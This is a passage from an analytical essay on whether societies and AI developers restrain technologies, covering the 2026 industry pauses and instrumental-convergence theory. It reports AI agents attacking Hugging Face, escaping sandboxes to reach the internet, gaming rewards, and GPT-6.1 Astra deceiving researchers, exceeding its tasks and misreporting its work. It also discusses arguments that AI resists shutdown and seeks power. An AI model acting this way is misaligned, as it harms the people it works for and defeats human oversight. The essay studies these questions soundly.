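Korzekwa also gives the main reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation, which is that it is hard to say who was tempted. A technology might have been worth a trillion dollars to society but no more than ten billion to any single company or government.

Those who could deploy a technology may receive little of its total benefit. The study estimates that a large country's net gain from geoengineering would be around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the worldwide benefit. An oil company would barely break even, and a coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot charge for. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by selling a vaccine two months sooner. Korzekwa is less sure, because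 demand was not changing that quickly and they might have sold about the same number of doses.

Korzekwa thinks this is only part of the explanation. Governments pay for public health in other ways, so their officials had some reason to want the benefits. He also sees social norms as a strong deterrent, since most people would see an oil executive who paid to spray the stratosphere as a villain.

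A determinist can instead make the weaker claim that people adopt any technology that somebody can profit from. But even if that is true, a society could leave most of a technology's potential unused indefinitely if the gains from it are spread thinly enough.

### A list of 160 candidates

Three cases cannot show how common restraint is. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation. He describes some in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

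Critics object that some of these technologies failed for ordinary technical or economic reasons. Electric cars sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States around 1900, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and suited to touring. But batteries were heavy and stored little energy, so electric cars had a much shorter range. That seems a better explanation, although the two are connected, since the short range also made electric cars less useful for touring.

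The sawmills are not a case of restraint either, because the investors were wrong about the law. Maas also includes the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving. It belongs with the late inventions, because nobody thought of it for some five thousand years and so nobody could have declined it during that time.

Maas warns about the opposite mistake. Once a government has dropped a weapon, historians may assume that it would never have worked, and plans that nobody carried out tend to be mentioned only in footnotes. A count of cases of restraint could therefore be too low as well as too high. Historians can settle a particular case by finding out what the people who cancelled the project believed at the time. If their papers show that they expected the project to work at an acceptable cost and stopped it for another reason, the case counts as restraint.

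### Substitutes and slow advantages

Barnett and colleagues would explain the successes by their rule that people can restrain a technology only if it has a good substitute or its advantages are slow to arrive. Nuclear power fits this rule fairly well. Countries that gave it up could burn coal and gas, and Italy became one of Europe's largest buyers of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants. After Russia invaded Ukraine, imported energy looked less dependable. World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Senate voted by 81 to 51 for a law that prepares this return. Italy's restraint had lasted almost four decades, and it weakened when the substitutes became less attractive. The law does not authorise any reactor, and Italy still has no permanent store for its old nuclear waste, according to the Los Angeles Times'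 *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026).

Substitutes do not explain why France and Italy chose differently, though, since both lacked oil. France responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors under a plan its government announced without a parliamentary debate, while Italians voted against nuclear power in two referendums.

Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the real test because no conventional bomb comes close to their destructive power. They are right that international efforts did not prevent many countries from building and stockpiling these weapons. But Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. If each programme belonged to a different state, roughly three-quarters of those states stopped or never began.

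Many of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons but didn't had a kind of substitute, because the United States had promised to defend them with its own. This explanation fits West Germany and Japan but is less convincing for Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and also gave up their programmes, though Swedish leaders may have privately counted on American help. So the record supports the claim that humanity could not forgo nuclear weapons altogether, but not the claim that every country able to build them would.

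The countries that kept nuclear weapons have also left much of the technology's potential unused. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima and 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, but nobody built it. American engineers planned to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions but never did. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

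Human cloning is weak evidence for either side. Most countries condemned or banned it after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Barnett and colleagues accept it as an apparent counterexample but reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed. Sandberg's simpler explanation, in *Differential Technology Development*, is that very few people want human cloning. If so, the bans have had little demand to restrain. Nobody knows whether they would survive strong demand.

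Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues have changed their claim. They begin by saying that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but end by saying this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. They seem to judge whether a technology has that advantage by the outcome.

The narrower claim is still useful because it fits the evidence better than the original. To test it, someone would have to rate each technology's advantage using documents written before anyone knew the outcome, such as military assessments or sales forecasts, and then check which technologies people adopted. Drago's complaint remains valid until someone does this.

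### Encryption and face recognition

Software is much harder to control than a reactor. In the early 1990s the American government treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, as a weapon that needed an export licence. Software companies could generally sell only weak versions abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in about 13 days. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

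In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while officials held copies of the keys. Few people outside the government wanted one, and the plan had failed by 1996. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a strong encryption program called PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters published the program's code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan back into a computer.

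Barnett and colleagues write that these controls collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper chip, but the government did not lift most of the export limits until January 2000. Until then, many people outside the United States had browsers with encryption that a determined student could break. Some websites still accepted the weak keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit this. Although the controls failed to stop strong encryption, they made the internet less secure for years.

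The companies that could have sold face recognition held it back themselves. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that Google had built a way to identify strangers from photographs and decided not to release it. Facebook suggested the names of friends in users' photographs, and its engineers later tested a camera that named the people in front of it, but the company never offered the public a search engine for strangers' faces.

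Clearview AI, a small American start-up, did build one. It copied billions of photographs from Facebook and other websites, and by the time The New York Times exposed it in January 2020, hundreds of police forces had used its product. Google's decision may have kept this kind of search from the public for several years. But the photographs were still online, and the methods for comparing faces were by then in published research. Courts and regulators have since limited who can buy from Clearview. In a 2022 settlement, for example, the company agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses in the United States.

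Both technologies were cheap to copy and needed no special building or material, but they differed in who wanted them. Millions of people needed encryption once they began to shop online, and American software firms lobbied against rules that made them lose sales to foreign rivals. Clearview needed only a few customers with money, and the people in its photographs had no say.

Sandberg describes a further difficulty, the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that releasing a technology would be a mistake, and that every company able to release it means well but has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. If the companies decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is about 10 per cent with two companies and 92 per cent with fifty (1 − 0.95^50). Google and Facebook were among very few companies that could have built a face search engine in 2011. By 2017 a start-up could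 build one, whether or not it shared their doubts.

### If every capability arrives in the end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". A war, a disaster or a worldwide halt that permanently ended research would break this condition, but a ban in one country would not.

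The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. The Science Museum in London completed one of Charles Babbage's mechanical calculators in 1991, almost 150 years after he designed it, but electronic computers had already provided the capability decades earlier. Sandberg notes that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be fairly simple ones that nobody will ever build. He also considers the conjecture satisfied if an advanced civilisation could produce a capability when it wanted to. On that reading, the conjecture supports a version of the invention claim but has no bearing on the use claim.

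It also has no date, so no delay could refute it. Someone who accepts it completely still has a reason to care when technologies arrive and in what order. Suppose a new weapon is certain to appear, and brings a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until somebody develops a complete defence. If the defence arrives ten years after the weapon, the total risk is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). If it arrives two years after, the risk is about 4 per cent, and if it arrives first, there is none.

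Differential technological development, the strategy that Dafoe thought would rarely work, tries to take advantage of this. Sandberg lists three kinds of technology worth speeding up. One makes a dangerous device safer, like the coded locks that American engineers began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Another protects people from the device, like seat belts, and a third replaces it with something less harmful. Encryption is a current example. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the methods in common use, so the American standards agency published replacements in 2024, before anyone had such a machine. Publishing early matters all the more because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later.

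Renewable energy is the largest example. Solar panels were once far too expensive to compete with coal, but their price has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number sold. After ten doublings, the price is about 11 per cent of what it was (0.8^10). The price fell as more panels were sold, but few people would buy them while they were expensive. Governments solved this problem with decades of research funding and subsidies, at first because they worried about running out of fossil fuels and later because of pollution and climate change.

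The cost of building nuclear power plants also fell with experience until about 1970, but then new rules and public opposition pushed it up. Korzekwa thinks the industry then learned more slowly because it was building fewer plants, which kept nuclear power expensive and discouraged construction further. In this way, a society that restrains the use of a technology can also hold back its development.

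Drago concludes from solar power that people can steer technology, and he is right about this example. But he overstates the shift to renewables when he says they provide close to half of all electricity. That figure is closer to their share of generating capacity. They produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024, a year in which the world also burned a record amount of coal. A good substitute makes it easier to give up an older technology, but somebody still has to close the coal plants. Germany closed its nuclear plants before its coal plants, and the 1,100 deaths a year were largely a result of that order.

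The strategy also requires people to know which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radio waves, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers.

### Conditions that favour restraint

Sandberg compared many attempted bans and found that none was completely effective. Bans worked best when a technology needed large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, and when one authority could impose the ban and enforce it. Research and open trade were easier to stop than private use, because scientists and companies mostly try to obey the law.

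Limiting a technology can be much easier when only a few companies produce it, as was the case with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. A few large companies made most of the supply, including the American firm DuPont, which made about a quarter, and these companies were already working on replacements.

AI has some of these features and lacks others. Developers train the most capable models in very large data centres, with chips that few companies can make. But Korzekwa points out that an inspector would struggle to tell a data centre training a dangerous model from one updating a search engine. Partial success might also not be enough, because a single AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste they produce. Maas adds that governments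 find it easier to abandon a project that earns nothing until it is finished, whereas AI companies can sell each model along the way.

| Condition | Why it helps | Case | Where restraint weakened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good substitutes | People lose little by going without | Nuclear power in Italy | Imported energy became less dependable, and Italy began to prepare for new reactors |
| Visible facilities | Inspectors and rivals can see who is building | Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them despite the pressure |
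| Few producers | A small number of agreements covers most of the supply | Ozone-destroying chemicals | In 2018 scientists detected new emissions, which they later traced partly to eastern China |
| Diffuse gains | No single actor earns enough to defy the others | Solar geoengineering | A country that suffered badly from heat might gain enough to act alone |
| Strong professional norms | Experts refuse to take part or to give approval | Human challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | Researchers ran a challenge trial once several vaccines had approval |

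## What AI developers did when they tried to hold back

An AI developer can usually sell a new model as soon as it works, so holding one back costs money straight away, but developers have done it several times. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI kept working on bigger models throughout this time, and in June 2020 it began to offer GPT-3, more than a hundred times as large, as a paid service.

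Google was cautious about chatbots for longer. It described its chatbots Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in 2021 but sold neither, partly because they might give false or offensive answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google executives told staff that mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a start-up. Google still announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

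Google may also have been reluctant to disturb its very profitable search business, so its motives were probably mixed. It remained cautious for nearly three years while nobody else had a popular chatbot, but gave up that caution less than four months after a competitor's chatbot became popular. Dafoe's theory of competition would predict this.

### Anthropic's conditional pledge

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. All earlier versions let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, but many people had taken the pledge to be unconditional.

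The new condition follows the logic of the two-rival game, in which a country that holds back alone can lose the advantage and still suffer the shared danger. Its drawback is that developers have the least reason to pause when they are level with one another and each has the most reason to hurry. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

Anthropic still withheld a model soon after weakening its pledge. In April, according to Gizmodo, it said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of the cybersecurity risks. By the end of August it was selling Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block prohibited cyber work, and giving some partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

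### The pauses of 2026

Several of the interruptions in 2026 affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

| Developer and start | What stopped | Reason given | How long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
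| OpenAI, summer | RL training on its latest models intended for release | Its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and signs that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks | Two weeks, but its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Some other research, under stricter controls |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests | Several weeks for most RL, with some environments still on hold on 31 August | Lower-risk RL |
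| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet | 11 days | Security tests |
| OpenAI, late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions | OpenAI dropped this version and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Stricter safety standards, with no incident behind them | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller-scale research |

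OpenAI explained its summer pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it restart. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored, and OpenAI said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

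The company was also slowing work on Astra, and said on 7 August that it would hold back development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

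OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company had built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The public product could do this work too, but OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests from everyone else. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round those refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

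Construction also continued. In the newsletter where it discussed the pacing of its models, OpenAI announced that it had joined a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. A company planning on that scale evidently expects to need much more computing power later, even if it slows training for a few weeks.

Some of Anthropic's interruptions were close to ordinary quality control. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's engineers threw away three days of training in February because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its main RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Faulty training environments make models worse as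 well as more dangerous, so a developer with no interest in safety might have done part of this.

The September pause was broader than OpenAI's summer pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and the use of tools. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports one remaining restriction, under which OpenAI will train its most capable models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

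This restriction may limit OpenAI more than the pause did. Its agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, and a model that trains offline may learn less about using the web. But OpenAI can drop the restriction at any time, because it decides what counts as adequate.

### A cancelled model and its successor

GPT-6.1 Astra was the only model in the table that a company planned to release and then dropped. OpenAI had expected to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a newspaper report that the model would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But in tests, it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also attributes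 the decision to the company's safety standards.

The fault also made the product worse, so even a developer who cared only about sales might have cancelled the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A business that asks an agent to tidy its accounts does not want it to open other files and then give a misleading report.

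GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about fifty days later. It scored 5.2 per cent higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It was also the first public model that OpenAI rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had cancelled one version because it behaved badly, then released another with an ability that it considered more dangerous than before. Whether the second version behaves much better is a separate question that matters greatly to its users.

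### Delay without renunciation

None of these developers permanently gave up an ability while a rival kept it. GPT-2, Google's chatbots and Astra, or their successors, all reached the public. Anthropic withheld Mythos from most customers but kept developing models of that kind. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra but still aimed to build an agent that could work alone for long periods.

The pauses still count against the strongest form of the technological imperative, on which competition leaves developers no choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work though no law required it. Anthropic's latest delay is the best evidence. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident caused it and that Anthropic announced it on 30 November, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving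 its models' abilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

A defender of the imperative can reply that a developer who stops for six weeks to repair its defences is preparing to go further. The developers describe their own pauses in much the same way. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in remarks reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing should mean developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. If they always meet those standards eventually, pacing affects only when an ability arrives. It would amount to renunciation only if a developer kept failing to meet the standard and still held back while its rivals went ahead.

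That has not happened yet. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it extends the delay for a year while OpenAI continues, the evidence will look quite different.

AI Impacts' stricter test, which doesn't count restraint motivated by self-protection, would exclude most of these episodes. OpenAI's summer pause was partly self-protection, because its agents had attacked another company and exposed OpenAI to legal and political trouble. The November delay is a better candidate, though Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier and had its own reasons to avoid a scandal.

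The public record may also be incomplete. It consists mostly of cases in which a company had something to explain. A developer that abandoned a dangerous line of research might never mention it, for fear of giving rivals the idea.

Secrecy causes a further problem in the two-rival game, because a pause can't make a rival more confident if the rival doesn't know about it. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it ended. For weeks OpenAI appeared to have paused alone, until Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had interrupted some of its training. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October. Even when a company reports its progress, outsiders may not be able to check it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's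 internal systems but had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them.

### Proposals to slow down together

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed, from pacing across the industry, which needs rules that everybody can verify. By the end of August, many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for more coordination across the industry, but no formal agreement existed. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that nobody had made AI developers agree to such a rule. He also mentioned a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test the leading models.

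Anthropic's Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic adopted the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

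A company gives up much less by endorsing a slower pace than by adopting one. Endorsements can still help, because they give each company some reason to think that the others would accept a rule. But none of the companies had said how much slower it would go, so nobody could have checked whether a company was keeping its word.

Amodei was more specific in a second essay on 30 November, where he also announced the delay to Anthropic's next model, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). He wanted a US law that made safety rules compulsory. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself.

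UA.News describes that limit in a fuller Chinese version of its article, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. For an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to help build later ones. Amodei compared the mechanism to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is apt because the rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest. Suppose each model builds the next in 120 days. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, cutting the number of new models from about three a year to fewer than two. If AI shortened the work to 30 days, the same wait would cut the number from about twelve a year to three. The real effect would be smaller, since a company could continue the work with its older models during the wait. A regulator would also have to decide which models were "significantly" more powerful, and companies would have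 a strong reason to make each step look small.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered within hours. They proposed a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it could protect against the risks of the new level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather give up superintelligence if creating it meant losing human control, but their proposal does not give the government a definite role or set a penalty for companies that break the limit.

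About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure such a limit. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), leading developers would agree not to take their models past a set level of perplexity until they could monitor the models well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1.

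OpenAI's published scores were about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Ordinary perplexity cannot fall below 1, so those figures must be on a different scale. Pachocki acknowledges the broader problem that companies calculate the measure differently. He also concedes that better reasoning methods, such as Kojima's early step-by-step prompt, can make a model more capable without changing its score. A perplexity limit would therefore restrict only one route to greater ability.

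### Whether a slowdown suits the leaders

A company that is already ahead may have selfish reasons to want everyone to slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat" three days after Amodei's first essay. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. Critics raised more objections in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress became public. One of its main lobbyists then promised to revise it.

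The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. He thinks business loses power over an issue as it becomes politically important. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic could dictate a law. It applies less well to the years after a law passes, when officials and company lawyers settle the details and most voters have stopped paying attention. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves the regulator to decide which companies those are.

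The proposals would also affect competition in opposite ways. Suppose the required tests cost any developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A ceiling on ability would hold back the leaders while everyone else caught up. Someone who suspects Anthropic of protecting its position therefore has more reason to question the testing requirements than the ceiling.

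Slowing down might also save the leaders money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, points out that each improvement in ability requires exponentially more spending, so investors may find it easier to see how a slower company would make a profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though the company also joined a major share index and received a favourable broker's rating that day. If slowing down is cheaper, companies are more likely to keep an agreement to do it. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but he also has a financial interest, because fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his chips.

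Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, a risk the chipmakers behind Moore's law would have faced too. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a collective slowdown would be legal. A legally required pause would avoid this problem, which is one reason Amodei wants legislation.

### What governments did

President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down and said that the United States would not do so. His administration was open to some oversight, though, since Siegler describes a White House plan in August to vet the most advanced models before general release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could expose a company that broke its safety promises, but the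 accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Even a strict American law would bind only companies within reach of American courts. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries, whose next exchange is due by November. Reporting accidents to each other may help the two governments trust each other a little more, but to rely on a joint slowdown, each would also need a way to check what the other was training.

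## Whether an AI system will itself use every ability it has

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their training in the summer of 2026 mainly because AI agents had done things nobody had asked them to do. People could use AI fully without an AI agent using all of its own abilities, and the reverse could also happen. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may need only a small part of its abilities in each conversation. A small firm might run an agent only once a month to check its accounts, but in that run the agent might search the web, write programs and open files the firm had forgotten about.

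The history of looms, telephones and nuclear reactors shows what people do with machines, but predicting what an agent will do requires a theory of how agents choose. For an AI system that chooses its own actions, employees are a closer precedent than tools. A bookkeeper who could steal from the firm usually doesn't, but it is unclear whether an AI model has anything that works like the conscience or fear of prison that restrains a bookkeeper.

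An agent can't use every ability it has, because using one can rule out using another. For example, a model that can answer a question correctly can usually also answer it wrongly, but it can't do both at once. A claim worth testing is that an agent will use any ability that helps with its goal, including abilities its operator never meant it to use. "Goal" here means an outcome that the agent reliably works towards, whether or not it has feelings about it.

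### Means that suit almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of such a theory in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a robot built only to play good chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It would also try to get more computing power to improve its play. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

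Nick Bostrom generalised the argument into what he called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. These include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He includes better technology because more efficient tools make almost any goal easier to reach. Bostrom's agent would therefore develop technology much as society does according to the full-use thesis.

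Even this theory predicts that an agent will use only the abilities that serve its goal. A chess robot that could also write sonnets would have no reason to write one unless it helped the robot win. The theory worries people because some abilities, such as getting into other computers or misleading a supervisor, are useful for so many goals.

### A result about random goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a reward function that gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

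Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single final state, A. Right leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three final states, B, C and D. Only the final state earns a reward, and the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. An optimal agent goes left only if A has the highest reward, so it goes left for a quarter of reward functions and right for the other three quarters. If right led to *n* final states instead of three, the agent would go right for *n*/(*n* + 1) of reward functions, or 99 per cent when *n* is 99.

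If A stands for "switched off", the result implies that most reward functions favour staying on, simply because there are more ways to be on than off.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2 and the power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers. (This matches the three quarters above only because the rewards are spread evenly.)

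The paper also proves that an action offering more power isn't always optimal for more reward functions. Suppose going up is worth 10 under 40 per cent of reward functions and nothing under the rest, while going down is always worth 1. Going up offers more power because its average reward is 4, compared with 1 for going down, but going down is optimal for 60 per cent of reward functions.

Real agents will seldom be perfectly optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) assumes only that changing some setting of the agent, such as its reward function, changes which outcome it aims for. Suppose an agent can go left to A, or right to B, C or D. If a reward function sends it to A, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D produces a reward function that sends it right. Reward functions that lead right therefore outnumber those that lead left by three to one.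 The argument doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever its rewards are.

### From random goals to trained models

Developers don't choose reward functions at random. If training reliably gives A a reward of 0.9, while B, C and D still get random rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that all three fall below 0.9 is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, so an optimal agent now usually goes left. Counting reward functions shows what would happen if nobody influenced the outcome, but not how well designers' steps against these drives will work. Omohundro's warning similarly concerns designers who take no such steps.

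A trained model does not necessarily try to maximise its reward, either. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes predictions about trained models only to the extent that they optimise the reward function used in training. Training makes behaviour that earned reward more common, which could produce a general tendency to maximise reward or a large collection of habits that happened to earn it. Turner himself made this objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

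In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asked what would follow if a rational agent's basic desires were random. He found that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

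A bias of this kind can be real and still predict very little. Suppose an agent has 101 possible actions, of which 100 lead to one final state each and one leads to a choice of three. There are 103 final states, so the action that keeps options open is optimal for about 2.9 per cent of reward functions, while each of the others is optimal for about 1 per cent. That action is three times as likely to be optimal as any other single action, but a different action is optimal for about 97 per cent of reward functions.

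Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but doubts that it helps much with prediction. Often we can't tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing its goal. For example, controlling a laboratory is more useful to an agent looking for a cure, while controlling a newspaper is more useful to one trying to win an election. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would include control of both the laboratory and the newspaper, so it would rank above the alternatives whatever the agent's goal. If he is right, instrumental convergence should be a poor guide to present agents, which have access to some accounts and files, and a better guide to much more capable ones.

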